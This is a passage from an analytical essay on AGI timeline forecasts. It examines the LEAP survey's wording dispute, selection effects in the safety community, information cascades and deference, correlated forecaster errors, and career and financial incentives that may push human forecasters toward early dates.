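The Forecasting Research Institute published no AGI date for the public, but it did ask all three groups when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more, as measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Superforecasters said 2028, experts 2030 and the public 2037. Superforecasters were chosen for their accuracy on mostly geopolitical questions, so a prior belief in AI can't easily explain why they named the earliest date.

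### The dispute over LEAP's wording

One of LEAP's most quoted results from 2025 was wrong as first published. Panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030, and the report said the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance. But the survey had asked them to estimate what percentage of LEAP panelists would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened.

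Yarrow Bouchard raised the problem in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025). Someone who is 51% sure that 30% of the panel will choose the slow scenario should answer 30%, and so should someone who is 99% sure. Their answers therefore don't show how likely either of them thinks slow progress is.

titotal, a pseudonymous blogger, showed that even a question about the panel's most popular choice would give a different number from a question about AI. Suppose someone thinks rapid progress is 23% likely. They give the panel a 90% chance of recognising it if it happens, and a 20% chance of declaring it by mistake if it doesn't. The probability that the panel will choose "rapid" is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%. At least one superforecaster on the panel later admitted to having misread the question.

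The corrected report gives 23% as the share of panelists whom the average expert expects to choose "rapid". Ezra Karger, a co-author, defended the question because researchers can objectively score a prediction about what a panel will say, but not an opinion about whether progress was "rapid". He also told titotal that each of the report's five main findings rested on several pieces of evidence, so the error had no large effect on them. titotal accepted that the error didn't invalidate the rest of the report.

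Bouchard had also objected that the scenarios included no option for little or no progress, which might have led people to treat fast progress as normal. In the slowest scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots load dishwashers in some homes. Another of the report's authors replied that panelists only had to choose the closest match, and that some of them thought the slowest scenario had already happened.

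If the scenarios did push answers toward faster progress, LEAP's experts expected even less progress than the report suggested, and the gap between them and the safety community is wider. The 2026 question about AGI could have the opposite bias, because panelists had to predict when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. A panelist who expects colleagues to be slow to admit it would name a later year than the one in which they expect AGI.

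### Workshops and missing opponents

LEAP's experts and the Summit's attendees differ partly because of who becomes a safety leader. Nuño Sempere, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, argued in January 2023 that the community's recruitment and training favour people who believe confident predictions of catastrophe. He thought the same processes favoured short timelines, though these were not his main subject.

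In his view, a small and intelligent community had spent years developing arguments about AGI, and no community had put the same effort into counterarguments. Another member of Samotsvety explained how this could happen without any dishonesty. People who find the case for AI risk absurd usually "bounce off" and do something else rather than spend years in the field as dissidents, so their objections never get the work that might have made them strong.

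Newcomers face this imbalance one at a time. Sempere had heard enthusiasts say that each new person has their own reasons for doubt, and that enthusiasts can convince them individually. A newcomer with one half-formed objection faces a community that has prepared answers to all the common ones. They may lose the argument even if the objection is sound, and they won't hear the better version that someone who left might have developed.

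Sempere's most serious charge was about training. He had taken part in ESPR, a rationality camp for young people that the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) organised until 2019, and he thought that taking people out of their normal lives for long periods made them more receptive to new ideas, true or false. He quoted a co-founder who had left CFAR as saying that its workshops had a usually hidden purpose of making people afraid of AI risk and possibly recruiting them.

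He qualified all this heavily, saying that he was reacting to a worldview from 2016 to 2019 that perhaps nobody still held, that ESPR had since tried to fix these problems, and that he didn't expect his experience there to generalise. He also didn't dismiss the subject, and gave a 40% chance that building advanced, power-seeking AI would become possible and affordable by 2070.

One reader who had attended two CFAR workshops, in 2013 and 2018, replied that neither had seemed dishonest. They also thought the imbalance of effort mattered less than Sempere supposed, because the field was old enough for both sides to have found most of the important arguments. Putting ten times as much effort into one side matters much less after a thousand arguments than after ten. This is a fair point about general arguments for AI risk, but it works less well for timelines, where new models keep providing new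 evidence to argue about.

The same reader thought social pressure outside the community distorted people's views even more, in the opposite direction. Others have similarly argued that many people expect AGI late partly because they don't want to sound like cranks. If so, the wider population in the worked example isn't a neutral baseline either.

An adviser at a careers charity denied that advising calls rely on charismatic persuasion, and described trying to stop people from deferring to advisers when they shouldn't. But a writer at the same charity was "definitely concerned" about selection for shorter timelines in the community. As a partial remedy, the writer asked experts what others in their field thought, as well as what they thought themselves.

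A group selected for its beliefs can still be right. Most full-time defenders of evolution also believe in it, as Sempere's colleague at Samotsvety acknowledged. Company leaders are probably among the most heavily selected forecasters, yet Todd found that a good rule would have been to expect whatever they promised within six months to take six to 18 months.

### What selection cannot explain

Selection can explain why the Summit's attendees and LEAP's experts give different forecasts at the same time. It can also move a group's median over time if new members replace old ones, but it can't change the forecast of someone who was there all along.

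LEAP provides a direct check because the same 264 experts and superforecasters answered the same question in the summer of 2025 and again in the spring of 2026. They predicted AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where credit cards rank at 7, electricity at 8 and the rise of humans at 10. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The change was modest, and some people lowered their forecasts, but changes in the group's membership can't explain it because the group was fixed.

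The evidence over a longer period is messier. In 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part in a tournament about existential risk. Hadshar and the tournament's organisers reported that the superforecasters gave AGI a 20.5% chance of arriving by 2050 and the experts 45.5%. Four years later, LEAP's medians imply a chance of roughly 40% by 2047 for superforecasters and 40% by 2050 for experts. The superforecasters appear to have doubled their estimate while the experts lowered theirs slightly. However, the 2022 experts had chosen to join a tournament about existential risk, while many of LEAP's are economists or policy researchers, so the change in who the experts were could have hidden a real change of opinion.

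Conference authors also revised their expectations. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that in 2022 they didn't expect AI to write simple Python code until about 2027. A year later they said 2025, though AI could arguably do it already. Selection also can't explain the revisions that Kokotajlo has published under his own name, which Lifland and colleagues plan to continue as new evidence comes in.

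Sempere also wrote that people who moved to the San Francisco Bay Area often came to see AI as more dangerous after they arrived. He suspected that leaders there treated arguments for short timelines as the rational ones, which gave newcomers a strong social incentive to be persuaded. Selection could explain why people who already expected AGI soon chose to move there, but not why newcomers changed their minds after arriving. To separate selection from social pressure, researchers would need to record people's timelines before they moved and again a year later, and compare them with those of similar people who didn't move.

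## How deference makes one argument count many times

People who move to the Bay Area could come to expect AGI sooner because they trust the people they meet there, even if no one pressures them. Deference means moving one's forecast toward another person's because of who holds it, without checking the reasons. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who has mentored many newcomers to AI safety, describes a common form of it in *Tools for deferring gracefully* (2025). At workshops, newcomers asked established experts what was important and what they should work on. He tried to make them see that they were adopting a consensus without examining it, but never figured out how.

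Asking experts is usually sensible, but counting their answers can mislead if the experts defer to one another. If ten people name the same date and nine of them took it from the tenth, a listener may mistake one forecast for ten independent ones.

### How a cascade forms

Even people who reason perfectly can end up copying one another. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) gives the standard explanation. A cascade starts when a person's best choice is to follow the people who chose before them, regardless of their own information. Nobody in the model wants to conform or fears a penalty for standing out.

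The three economists modelled people deciding whether to adopt a new behaviour, but their model also fits questions such as whether AGI will arrive "soon" or "late". Suppose both answers are equally likely at the start. Each person has one private piece of evidence, which points to the right answer 70% of the time. They announce their answers in turn, and everyone hears the earlier answers but not the evidence behind them.

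Ana speaks first and has only her own evidence, so she announces whatever it suggests, say "soon". Ben can tell what Ana's evidence was. If his also points to "soon", he agrees. If it points to "late", the two cancel out, and he tosses a coin.

If Ben also says "soon", Chloe should say "soon" too, even if her own evidence points to "late". Ana's answer cancels out Chloe's evidence, and Ben's answer is further evidence for "soon", because he is more likely to have had evidence for it than to have tossed a coin. Chloe has a 57% chance of being right if she follows them and a 43% chance if she follows her own evidence.

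Dev speaks next. He knows that Chloe would have said "soon" whatever her evidence was, so he learns nothing from her answer. He and everyone after him are in the same position she was. Even the thousandth person's answer depends only on Ana's evidence and perhaps Ben's. If Ana and Ben had disagreed, the process would have started again with Chloe in Ana's position.

If each person's evidence is right with probability *p*, Ana and Ben start a correct cascade with probability *p*(1 + *p*)/2 and a wrong one with probability (1 − *p*)(2 − *p*)/2. At 70% accuracy, these are 59.5% and 19.5%. In the remaining 21% of cases they disagree, and the next two people face the same odds. About a quarter of cascades are therefore wrong (19.5 / (59.5 + 19.5)).

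Ana alone would have been wrong 30% of the time, so an endless line of people does barely better than one person. If 25 people had pooled their evidence and gone with the majority, they would have been wrong about 2% of the time.

People in the model at least know that a cascade is weak evidence, so they give "soon" only a 75% chance of being right, however many people say it. Someone who mistook ten such answers for ten independent pieces of evidence would be more than 99.9% sure. People who hear the same timeline all week at work, at lunch and on podcasts are probably prone to some of this overconfidence.

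### Leaders, news and exact dates

A slightly better-informed leader can make a group's judgement worse. Suppose people give their judgements in turn, starting with Ana, whose evidence is right 71% of the time, while everyone else's is right 70% of the time. Ben and everyone after him will copy Ana without revealing their own evidence, so everyone will be right 71% of the time. If Ana's evidence is right only 69% of the time, Ben will trust his own. Chloe can then combine Ana's evidence, Ben's and her own, and will be right about 78% of the time. Bikhchandani and colleagues think the best-informed person will often go first, because that person gains least by waiting for others.

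Cascades are also fragile. Because everyone knows that a cascade depends on very little evidence, a public announcement can break it even if it is less informative than one person's private evidence. In an example with 75% accuracy and 1,000 people, the chance of ending in a correct cascade rose from 81% with no announcements to 98% with an average of ten. Conformity that depends on punishment can instead become harder to break as more people join.

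AI companies constantly release new models and test results, so a pure cascade about timelines shouldn't last long if it is wrong. Metaculus timeline forecasts have reversed direction since 2024, which fits a fragile consensus better than a rigid norm. However, people who were just responding to evidence would also have changed their forecasts in both directions.

Timelines also differ from the model in that people can give any date or probability. A footnote in the 1992 paper cites a proof that behaviour generally converges on the right answer when people can choose from a continuous range. Someone who says 2036 when everyone else says 2033 reveals some of their own evidence, which they couldn't do by choosing "soon" or "late". *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a review of later research, concludes that people who learn from others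 can pool their information efficiently or stop learning completely.

Cascades are therefore more likely when people leave out the details. A listener learns much less from "she has short timelines", or from the news that a friend has left a PhD to work on AI safety, than from a full probability distribution. If most people hear about timelines through such remarks and news, they are closer to Chloe's position than to that of forecasters who exchange exact numbers.

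### Fifty forecasts that are worth two

Even without a cascade, people who read the same reports and talk to the same colleagues tend to make the same mistakes, so the average of their forecasts is less reliable than the average of as many independent forecasts.

Statisticians describe this overlap with a correlation, *r*, between the errors of any two forecasters. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. If each forecast's error has variance σ², the average of *n* independent forecasts has an error variance of σ²/*n*. With correlation *r*, the variance rises to σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. The group is therefore only as informative as this number of independent forecasters:

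*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

| Forecasters | Worth if *r* = 0.1 | Worth if *r* = 0.5 | Worth if *r* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 50 | 8.5 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

A group of forecasters can never provide more information than 1/*r* independent forecasters, where *r* is the correlation between their errors. If that correlation is 0.5, 50 forecasters provide about as much information as two independent ones. So would 1,000 forecasters, or the 59 leaders who answered the Summit survey. Adding one equally skilled outsider whose errors were unrelated to theirs would provide about 50% more information.

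Nobody knows how strongly forecasters' errors about AI timelines are correlated. To estimate this, researchers would need many forecasts by the same people about events that have already happened. Deference would explain only part of the correlation, since two people who never talk can still misread the same test result in the same way. But even if the correlation were only 0.1, a survey of 1,000 people would carry less information than ten independent opinions.

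### When people see each other's estimates

An experiment by Jan Lorenz and colleagues (2011) shows how sharing estimates can bring people into agreement without making them more accurate. They paid 144 students in Zurich for accurate estimates of numerical facts about Switzerland, such as its population density and number of murders. The students answered each question five times. Between rounds, some learned nothing about the others' answers, some saw the average and some saw every estimate.

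When students saw other people's estimates, their own estimates moved closer together and they became more confident, but the group's average did not become meaningfully more accurate. As the range of answers narrowed, the truth often ended up near its edge or outside it. If experts' AI timelines have converged in the same way, anyone who treats the range of their opinions as the range of plausible dates could be seriously wrong.

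Simon Farrell reanalysed the data later that year and found that individual students had improved by seeing the others' answers, even though the group's average hadn't. Deference can therefore help the person who defers while leaving everyone else with less to learn from them. A newcomer who adopts the local median may well have a better forecast than before, but gives the group no new evidence.

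The effect on the group depends partly on who listens to whom. In 2017 Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola ran a similar experiment with online networks. When everyone had the same number of contacts, sharing estimates made the average more accurate, because people who started closer to the truth changed their answers less. When everyone could see one central person's estimate, the group moved toward it, which helped only if that moved the group toward the truth.

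Discussing estimates may work better than just seeing other people's. Joaquin Navajas and colleagues (2018) asked thousands of people at an event in Buenos Aires to answer factual questions, then had them discuss some of the questions in groups of five. Averaging the answers that just a few groups agreed on gave a more accurate result than averaging everyone's initial answers.

These experiments used questions with known answers. Some participants had probably seen the relevant facts before, so they had good reason to stick to their estimates. It is less clear that people with accurate AI timelines would know to stick to theirs, since nobody has seen AGI arrive.

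### Whom the forum trusted

In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (October 2022), Clarke suspected that the safety community resembled a network with a few central people. Many people were reporting timelines, but few seemed to have worked them out for themselves or said where they came from. All of the community's knowledge about timelines might stem from "the same (e.g.) ten people". If so, members would mistake each other's views for independent ones and become too confident.

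For *Deference on AI timelines*, Clarke (2023) asked users of LessWrong and the effective altruism forum whom they deferred to most, second-most and third-most, and received 91 responses. The two most common answers were Ajeya Cotra and the respondent's own independent view, each at least twice as common as any other. Kokotajlo, Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano and Holden Karnofsky came next. Clarke counted Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky as a single cluster because their views depended on similar assumptions or arguments.

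The respondents were volunteers, and some may have claimed an independent view because that sounds better than admitting they borrowed one. Clarke had expected fewer claims of independence and less variety among the people named. But some of the less prominent people named may themselves have deferred to Cotra or Kokotajlo, so the survey could also understate how concentrated the influence was.

If many forum users relied on Cotra, their forecasts would have moved earlier when she changed her median from 2050 to 2040. An observer who polled them before and after might have concluded that dozens of people had independently reconsidered the evidence. If she had moved her median to 2060 instead, their forecasts would have moved later in the same way.

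In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a 2025 debate with Benson-Tilsen, Demski says that his median forecast for superintelligence depended on whom he had been talking with. It was decades away if he had been talking with Benson-Tilsen or another researcher, Sam Eisenstat, and less than ten years away if he had been talking with Kokotajlo or Samuel Buteau. Overall, his timelines became shorter.

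By the time of the debate, Demski had settled on relatively short timelines. He had concluded from OpenAI's reasoning model o1 that the labs could change their methods when the old ones stopped working, and from *AI 2027* that AI could speed up its own development while remaining weak at other things. Benson-Tilsen had told him to "argue or update", and Demski wanted to see whether his view would hold up to argument.

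Demski first compared successive models to pupils moving from elementary school to graduate school, and said it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped at human level. Benson-Tilsen replied that these models learn mostly from text written by humans, which could well hold them near human level. Demski agreed that this defeated his argument as written, but he kept his conclusion because newer training methods reward correct answers rather than imitation of people.

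A critic could say that Demski had reached his conclusion first and was now looking for reasons. But people often have several reasons for a belief and give up the weakest. We can't tell from his account which happened, but he did expose his reasoning to someone who disagreed, which a person who merely repeated Kokotajlo's median could not have done.

### Borrowed arguments

Benson-Tilsen thinks many other people with short timelines could not defend them. In a separate LessWrong discussion, he accepted that there are legitimate reasons to expect AGI soon, and that people with short timelines can recite those reasons. But he argued that many of these people had adopted the timeline first and picked up the reasons later, without trying to work out for themselves when AGI would come.

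One participant replied that people should change their minds in response to other people's arguments, and that most of them do check whether those arguments seem true. The participant had taken most of their ideas about timelines from others, but had evaluated them. Benson-Tilsen doubted that most people check carefully enough. In his view, someone who has can discuss examples under questioning, name open problems and say what would change their mind. He said many of the people he talked to could not do this.

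Another participant pointed out that people form almost all their hard-to-verify beliefs this way, and that it often works well. Benson-Tilsen mostly agreed, but thought timelines were an unusually bad subject for it. He argued that the field is so uncertain that its consensus deserves less trust, that hype is strong, and that many decisions depend on the answer, including those of funders who he said had cited short timelines to him. He compared it to the origin of COVID-19, on which entire communities confidently hold opposite views.

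When a hundred people check the same argument and find it plausible, they mainly show that it has no obvious flaw. There is still only one argument, and they could all have missed the same mistake. A belief can still be true when people get their reasons for it from other people. Most people who trust vaccines, for example, would struggle in a debate with a determined opponent.

A reader of Clarke's post observed that when an expert gives technical reasons for an AGI date, listeners can think the reasons persuaded them when they are really deferring to the expert. The reasons are usually selective too, because someone explaining why AGI is close may leave out the best objections.

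Benson-Tilsen includes himself in this criticism. In *The problem of graceful deference* (2025), he says that in 2016 he gave people technical reasons for his work on decision theory, the study of rational choice. He now wishes he had told them he was doing it mainly because Yudkowsky was. He believes the consensus on AGI within a decade is overconfident and less of a consensus than it seems. If people named their sources, he could criticise those sources' arguments instead of "an amorphous unaccountable ooze".

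Wei Dai, another longtime member of LessWrong, asked why people planning careers in AI risk had deferred to Yudkowsky on strategy instead of studying it themselves. Benson-Tilsen answered that nobody can become an expert on every important question, least of all when starting out. That is a good excuse for a first-year student, but a weaker one for someone who has spent five years in the field, especially if their choice of project depends on AI timelines.

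### Better evidence inside the labs

The strongest defence of deference is that some people know more. Staff at frontier labs have early access to models and see which experiments fail. An outsider who ignored their forecasts to think independently would be throwing away evidence.

Deferring to someone with better evidence can be correct. Suppose a lab employee has evidence that AGI will arrive "soon", of a kind that is right 90% of the time, while an outsider has evidence for "late" that is right 70% of the time. If both answers were equally likely at the start, the outsider should defer after hearing the employee's forecast, and give "soon" a probability of 79%. If ten of the employee's friends then repeat the forecast, the probability should stay at 79%, because they have added no new evidence.

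Another reader of Clarke's post described a similar case from 2018. More than a dozen people told this reader that AI would soon reach a new level of ability. When asked why, they said that many smart people they trusted were saying so. The reader questioned a couple of those people and traced the prediction to Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. The prediction came true about a year later, though the reader no longer remembered what the ability was.

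The people who trusted Hassabis were right, and he probably had private evidence. But the dozen believers still amounted to roughly one source, because if he had been wrong, they would all have been wrong. Almost none of them could explain the prediction. It also concerned the near future, where inside knowledge helps most. Seeing an unreleased model may help someone a lot in predicting what the public will see next year, but much less in predicting whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2045.

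Staff at one lab also see the same models, so much of their private evidence is shared. Some already expected AGI soon when they joined. If a researcher arrived expecting it in 2060 and now says 2032, they have probably learned something inside the lab. A colleague who has said 2032 since before joining provides less evidence that the lab's private information points to that date.

Private evidence can't fully explain a disagreement that everyone knows about. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two rational people who start from the same assumptions and know each other's current estimates cannot knowingly continue to disagree. They don't need to share their evidence, because each estimate already reflects it. Members of the LEAP panel can read what lab leaders predict, yet most still expect AGI much later. They must mean something different by AGI, start from different assumptions,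 or doubt the leaders' judgement or candour. Anyone who defers to the labs is also taking a side on those questions.

People choosing a forecaster to follow should consider the forecaster's track record as well as how long they have studied the subject. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* accepts two common reasons for giving Yudkowsky's views extra weight: he has probably thought about AI risk for longer than anyone else, and he developed many of the original arguments. But it also describes a series of dramatic and apparently overconfident predictions he made about when technologies would arrive, and judges that this record at least cancels out those advantages.

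### When cascades favoured later dates

People with short timelines have made the same complaint about deference. Some years ago, two forum users argued over whether to call a forecast of 20 years or more "long". One worried that presenting short timelines as the reasonable view, without solid public arguments for them, could start an information cascade. The other, apparently Kokotajlo, replied that cascades were already a big problem in the opposite direction, and were among the main reasons people's timelines were as long as they were.

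He offered a poll from Kokotajlo (2021), *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, as weak evidence. Kokotajlo asked readers to imagine that computers had suddenly become a trillion times faster in 2016, and asked how likely it was that researchers would then have built transformative AI by the end of 2020. Transformative AI means AI with effects as large as the industrial revolution. Kokotajlo described five projects that might have succeeded, including a simulation of evolution and a game-playing system as large as a human brain.

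Cotra's forecasting model depended heavily on this question. Her best guess corresponded roughly to a 50% chance of success. Kokotajlo calculated that someone who answered 80% should have a median forecast for transformative AI of around 2040, instead of her 2050.

Kokotajlo's inside view, the forecast he would make from his own reasoning alone, was 99%. His all-things-considered view, which also accounted for other people's judgement and for possibilities he hadn't thought of, was 90%. He said other people's inside views also implied notably shorter timelines than their all-things-considered views. If everyone had moved toward a later consensus and announced only the adjusted number, the consensus would have looked better supported than it was.

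The poll is limited evidence for that claim. Respondents answered a question about an imaginary amount of computing power rather than a date, and they had just read a case for a high number. Their adjustments may also have been improvements. Kokotajlo called his own inside view "obviously overconfident", and a forecaster who thinks that should move away from it. Kokotajlo also expected a bias toward later dates for other reasons, including the stigma attached to short timelines and the reluctance of some people who held them to publish arguments that might help someone build dangerous AI.

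Both forum users could have been right about how deference works. When Cotra's 2050 was the best-known forecast in the community, people who deferred would have moved toward 2050, including those whose own reasoning suggested 2035. If the best-known forecast today is 2030, deference moves people toward 2030. It amplifies whichever forecast is best known, early or late. The explanation for why early dates became the best known has to come from the evidence, from who joined the community, or from what its members gain by believing in early dates.

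Forecasters can reduce the double counting while still deferring to others. *Tools for deferring gracefully* recommends that they name the people they rely on and, when they adjust a probability toward other people's views, also share the unadjusted number. Some forecasters already try to avoid starting cascades. One of them independently gives even odds that AI will fully automate AI research within five years. This forecaster usually reports a number close to that, and says that deferring to others would make the median somewhat later.

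## How money, careers and standing reward short timelines

Some people move their timelines toward their colleagues' because agreeing benefits them, whether or not it makes their forecasts more accurate. They may want a promotion, or just to stop having the same argument. This differs from deferring to an expert, which people do in the hope of forecasting better.

### A forecaster who wants to fit in

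Suppose a researcher privately expects AGI in 2045 but works in a group whose median forecast is 2033. She wants to name a date close to what she believes, but also close to what her colleagues say. One simple way to describe her choice is that she picks the report that minimises

(report − *b*)² + *k*(report − *m*)²

Here *b* is her private forecast, *m* is the group's median, and *k* is how much she cares about fitting in compared with being right. The best choice is a weighted average:

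report = (*b* + *k*·*m*) / (1 + *k*)

She says 2045 if *k* is 0, 2041 if *k* is 0.5, and 2039 if she cares equally about both, though her private forecast is 2045 in every case. Economists call it herding when someone reports a forecast closer to the group's than their own evidence supports.

The same formula moves early forecasts later. With *k* at 0.5, a colleague who privately expects AGI in 2027 says 2029. If everyone in the group behaves this way, the spread of stated dates shrinks by a third, but the median stays at 2033. Like deference, a wish to fit in can keep a group at an early or late date, but it can't explain how the group arrived at that date.

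A reward for early dates could explain it. Suppose each researcher also gains a little for every year she takes off her forecast, enough that she would take off three years if she didn't care about fitting in. With *k* at 0.5, she takes off only two at first, because she doesn't want to stray from the group. Her colleagues do the same, so the median falls to 2031, and staying close to the group now means giving an earlier date. The median keeps falling until it reaches 2030, three years earlier than where it started. The researcher who privately expects AGI in 2045 now says 2038.

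These weights are invented. Real employers and audiences might reward agreement, early dates or something else. Economists have studied these rewards most closely among professional forecasters.

### Evidence from professional forecasters

Copying other people can be a sensible career move. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, modelled managers who care about their reputations and found that they sometimes imitate other managers' investments and ignore substantial information of their own. In the model, skilled managers tend to notice the same things, while unskilled managers guess. Two managers who agree therefore look skilled even if they turn out to be wrong, because the same surprise could have misled them both, whereas a manager who is wrong alone looks like a guesser.

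Ottaviani and Sørensen, in a comment also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that managers in this model may herd even if skilled people don't notice the same things. Either way, these managers copy others to protect themselves, unlike people in an information cascade.

Junior staff seem to have the most to fear from standing out. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, studied analysts who predict companies' profits. Inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts. Among equally accurate analysts, the inexperienced ones were also more likely to lose their jobs over bold forecasts, and they stayed closer to the consensus. If AI labs treat their staff similarly, new hires, who have said the least in public about timelines, have the strongest reason to agree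 with their colleagues.

That study explains why analysts stay close to the consensus, but not why a consensus would be too optimistic. *Analyzing the Analysts* (Hong and Kubik, 2003) found that analysts were also rewarded for optimism. Its data cover about 12,000 analysts at 600 brokerages from 1983 to 2000. Extremely accurate analysts were about 52% more likely than others to move to a more prestigious brokerage. But among equally accurate analysts, those who usually forecast higher profits than the consensus were 90% more likely to move up and 38% less likely to move down.

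The likely reason is that optimistic analysts help their employers sell shares. Accuracy mattered less for analysts who covered companies whose shares their own brokerage was bringing to market. It also mattered less between 1996 and 2000, at the height of the internet stock boom, and there is slightly weaker evidence that optimism mattered more in those years. Hong and Kubik found a similar but smaller pattern when they looked at which analysts brokerages chose to cover the most important companies.

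AI labs are also raising money during a boom, and they may have less reason than a brokerage to reward accuracy. A profit forecast can be checked within months or a few years, but a researcher who predicts AGI in 2035 may have changed jobs twice before anyone can check. On the other hand, forecasting is an analyst's main job, while labs hire most of their researchers to build models, so a manager might not know or care when a good engineer expects AGI. Testing the comparison would require records of researchers' stated timelines and later promotions.

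Fame can reward forecasters for departing from the consensus, even when they share its beliefs. *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum, 1999) models forecasters who gain publicity by being right when few others are. Suppose 100 forecasters agree that AGI has a 20% chance of arriving before 2030, a 40% chance in the 2030s and a 40% chance later, and that those who name the right period will share a prize. If all 100 say "the 2030s", each can expect 0.4% of the prize on average. A forecaster who alone switches to "before 2030" has a 20% chance of winning all of it.

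Forecasters will keep switching answers until 20 of them say "before 2030", 40 say "the 2030s" and 40 say "later". Each can then expect 1% of the prize whichever period they name. An audience would think the 100 forecasters disagreed, even though they all hold the same view.

Real forecasters behaved somewhat like this. Laster and colleagues examined 1,197 forecasts of US economic growth from 1976 to 1995. Independent forecasters, who benefit most from publicity, differed from the consensus by an average of 0.82 percentage points. Those at industrial corporations, who mainly helped their employers plan, differed by 0.37 points. The type of employer explained about 10% of the variation in how far forecasters were from the consensus, but less than 1% of the variation in whether they were above or below it.

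Publicity can therefore reward forecasts later than the consensus as well as earlier ones, which fits the attention that Karpathy and Marcus have received for doubting that AGI is close. But the prize in the model goes to people who turn out to be right, and someone who forecasts AGI in 2060 would have to wait decades to collect it.

Laster and colleagues also describe a "Rolodex hypothesis", in which journalists know whom to call for an extreme view, so extreme forecasters get publicity whether or not they are right. If journalists choose AI experts this way, forecasts of "next year" and "never" should both get more airtime than forecasts of "around 2040".

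### What labs gain from early dates

AI companies have a financial reason to favor short timelines, because investors would probably pay more for a company that may soon sell AI able to do most human work. In 2025, readers of a new guide to careers in AI safety argued over whether it should have quoted company leaders' timelines. One thought that competition for investment almost forces leaders to give early dates. The guide's author replied that someone who wants to know how fast cars will be in five years should ask the car industry. Another reader answered that car makers would exaggerate too, because it might win them more government support. Company leaders have the best information about timelines but also the most to gain from short ones, so it is hard to separate their information from their bias.

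Another reader pointed out that the companies' revenue projections looked modest next to their talk of AGI. OpenAI was reportedly projecting about $100–120 billion for 2029 and Anthropic $34.5 billion for 2027, while Microsoft already took in about $250 billion a year. If the companies talked about early AGI mainly to attract investors, it is odd that their projections seemed to leave it out.

The guide's author suspected that OpenAI thought investors wouldn't believe higher figures. A critic asked whether OpenAI was telling the truth when it said AGI would come soon and lying when it implied otherwise. The projections turned out to be cautious. By Todd's count, the two companies' combined revenue was running at $100 billion a year by July 2026. This is evidence against the idea that these companies exaggerate everything they tell investors, but it doesn't show that their AGI dates are right.

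Employees who own shares in their lab also have a financial stake in short timelines. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) argues that investments in today's leading AI companies are most valuable if AI research becomes fully automated soon. A longer wait leaves more time for an industry slump, or for rivals to overtake the current leaders. Some of the safety community's wealth comes from such investments too. An employee with most of their savings in a lab's shares has a reason to hope for early AGI, and hoping for something sometimes leads people to believe it.

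The evidence for this kind of wishful forecasting is mixed. In 1990 the economist Takatoshi Ito found that exchange-rate forecasters tended to predict whatever would benefit their employers, but he couldn't tell whether they did so deliberately. Laster and colleagues found no such tendency in forecasts of economic growth, but cautioned that their data didn't separate firms that gain a lot from growth from those that gain little. AI lab staff are more like the exporters and importers in Ito's study, because it is clear which forecast would make them richer.

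A lab's mission may favor short timelines as much as its share price does. People work long hours at frontier labs partly because they think the next few years will be decisive, and recruiters can offer candidates a part in those years. A colleague who expects AGI in 2055 implies that the others didn't need to hurry, or perhaps even to join. That colleague can seem like a poor choice to lead an important project even if everyone is being honest.

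### Jessica Taylor's charge and its critics

Jessica Taylor, an AI safety researcher, described similar incentives in 2019, before ChatGPT. In an essay calling short timelines a scam, she argued that social pressures were distorting discussion of AI toward early dates. She cited a survey in which 73% of technology executives expected AGI-like systems within ten years as a sign that the distortion had spread well beyond a small community. She also discussed AI researchers' attacks on Gary Marcus on Twitter for criticising their methods, and objected to people keeping their reasons for short timelines private.

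The word "scam" drew immediate objections. A well-known blogger said Taylor was describing honest people with unconscious biases, and that calling them scammers was unfair. Taylor answered that a pyramid scheme works the same way whether or not its organiser knows it is one. A researcher she had quoted from the Twitter argument wrote that she had taken his words out of context, and that he was more sceptical of early AGI than Marcus was. Taylor apologised and added a note to the essay.

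The blogger's deeper objection was that someone could write an equally persuasive essay about bias toward long timelines. Taylor accepted that people also feel pressure to hold mainstream opinions, which in 2019 included fairly long timelines. She said one could model that pressure alongside the others, but she hadn't estimated which pressures were stronger. A list of reasons to exaggerate in one direction can't show whether a community's forecasts are too short or too long overall.

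The blogger also observed that most of the people he knew with short timelines worked at nonprofits, so they had no product to sell. Another reader thought nonprofits and academics had even more reason than businesses to call a new technology extremely dangerous, because governments and donors then need their advice. This is a fair point, but it applies more to claims that AI is dangerous than to predictions of when the danger will arrive. An expert on a threat 30 years away can still find work, though probably less than if the threat were close.

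Taylor may also have seen mostly the weaker arguments for early dates, because some people withhold arguments that might help someone build dangerous AI. As a compromise, one participant proposed that these people publish their probabilities and say roughly how much of their confidence comes from reasons they won't share. Outsiders would still have to take those reasons on trust, but they would know roughly how much of the confidence depended on them.

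Six years later, one participant in the discussion wrote that they had greatly underestimated AI's practical and economic effects, and that AI's boosters, whatever their incentives, had been "straightforwardly directionally correct in 2019". Taylor may still have been right about the incentives. If someone has a reason to exaggerate, listeners should give their forecast less weight, but they shouldn't conclude that the opposite is true.

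### Grants and standing in the safety community

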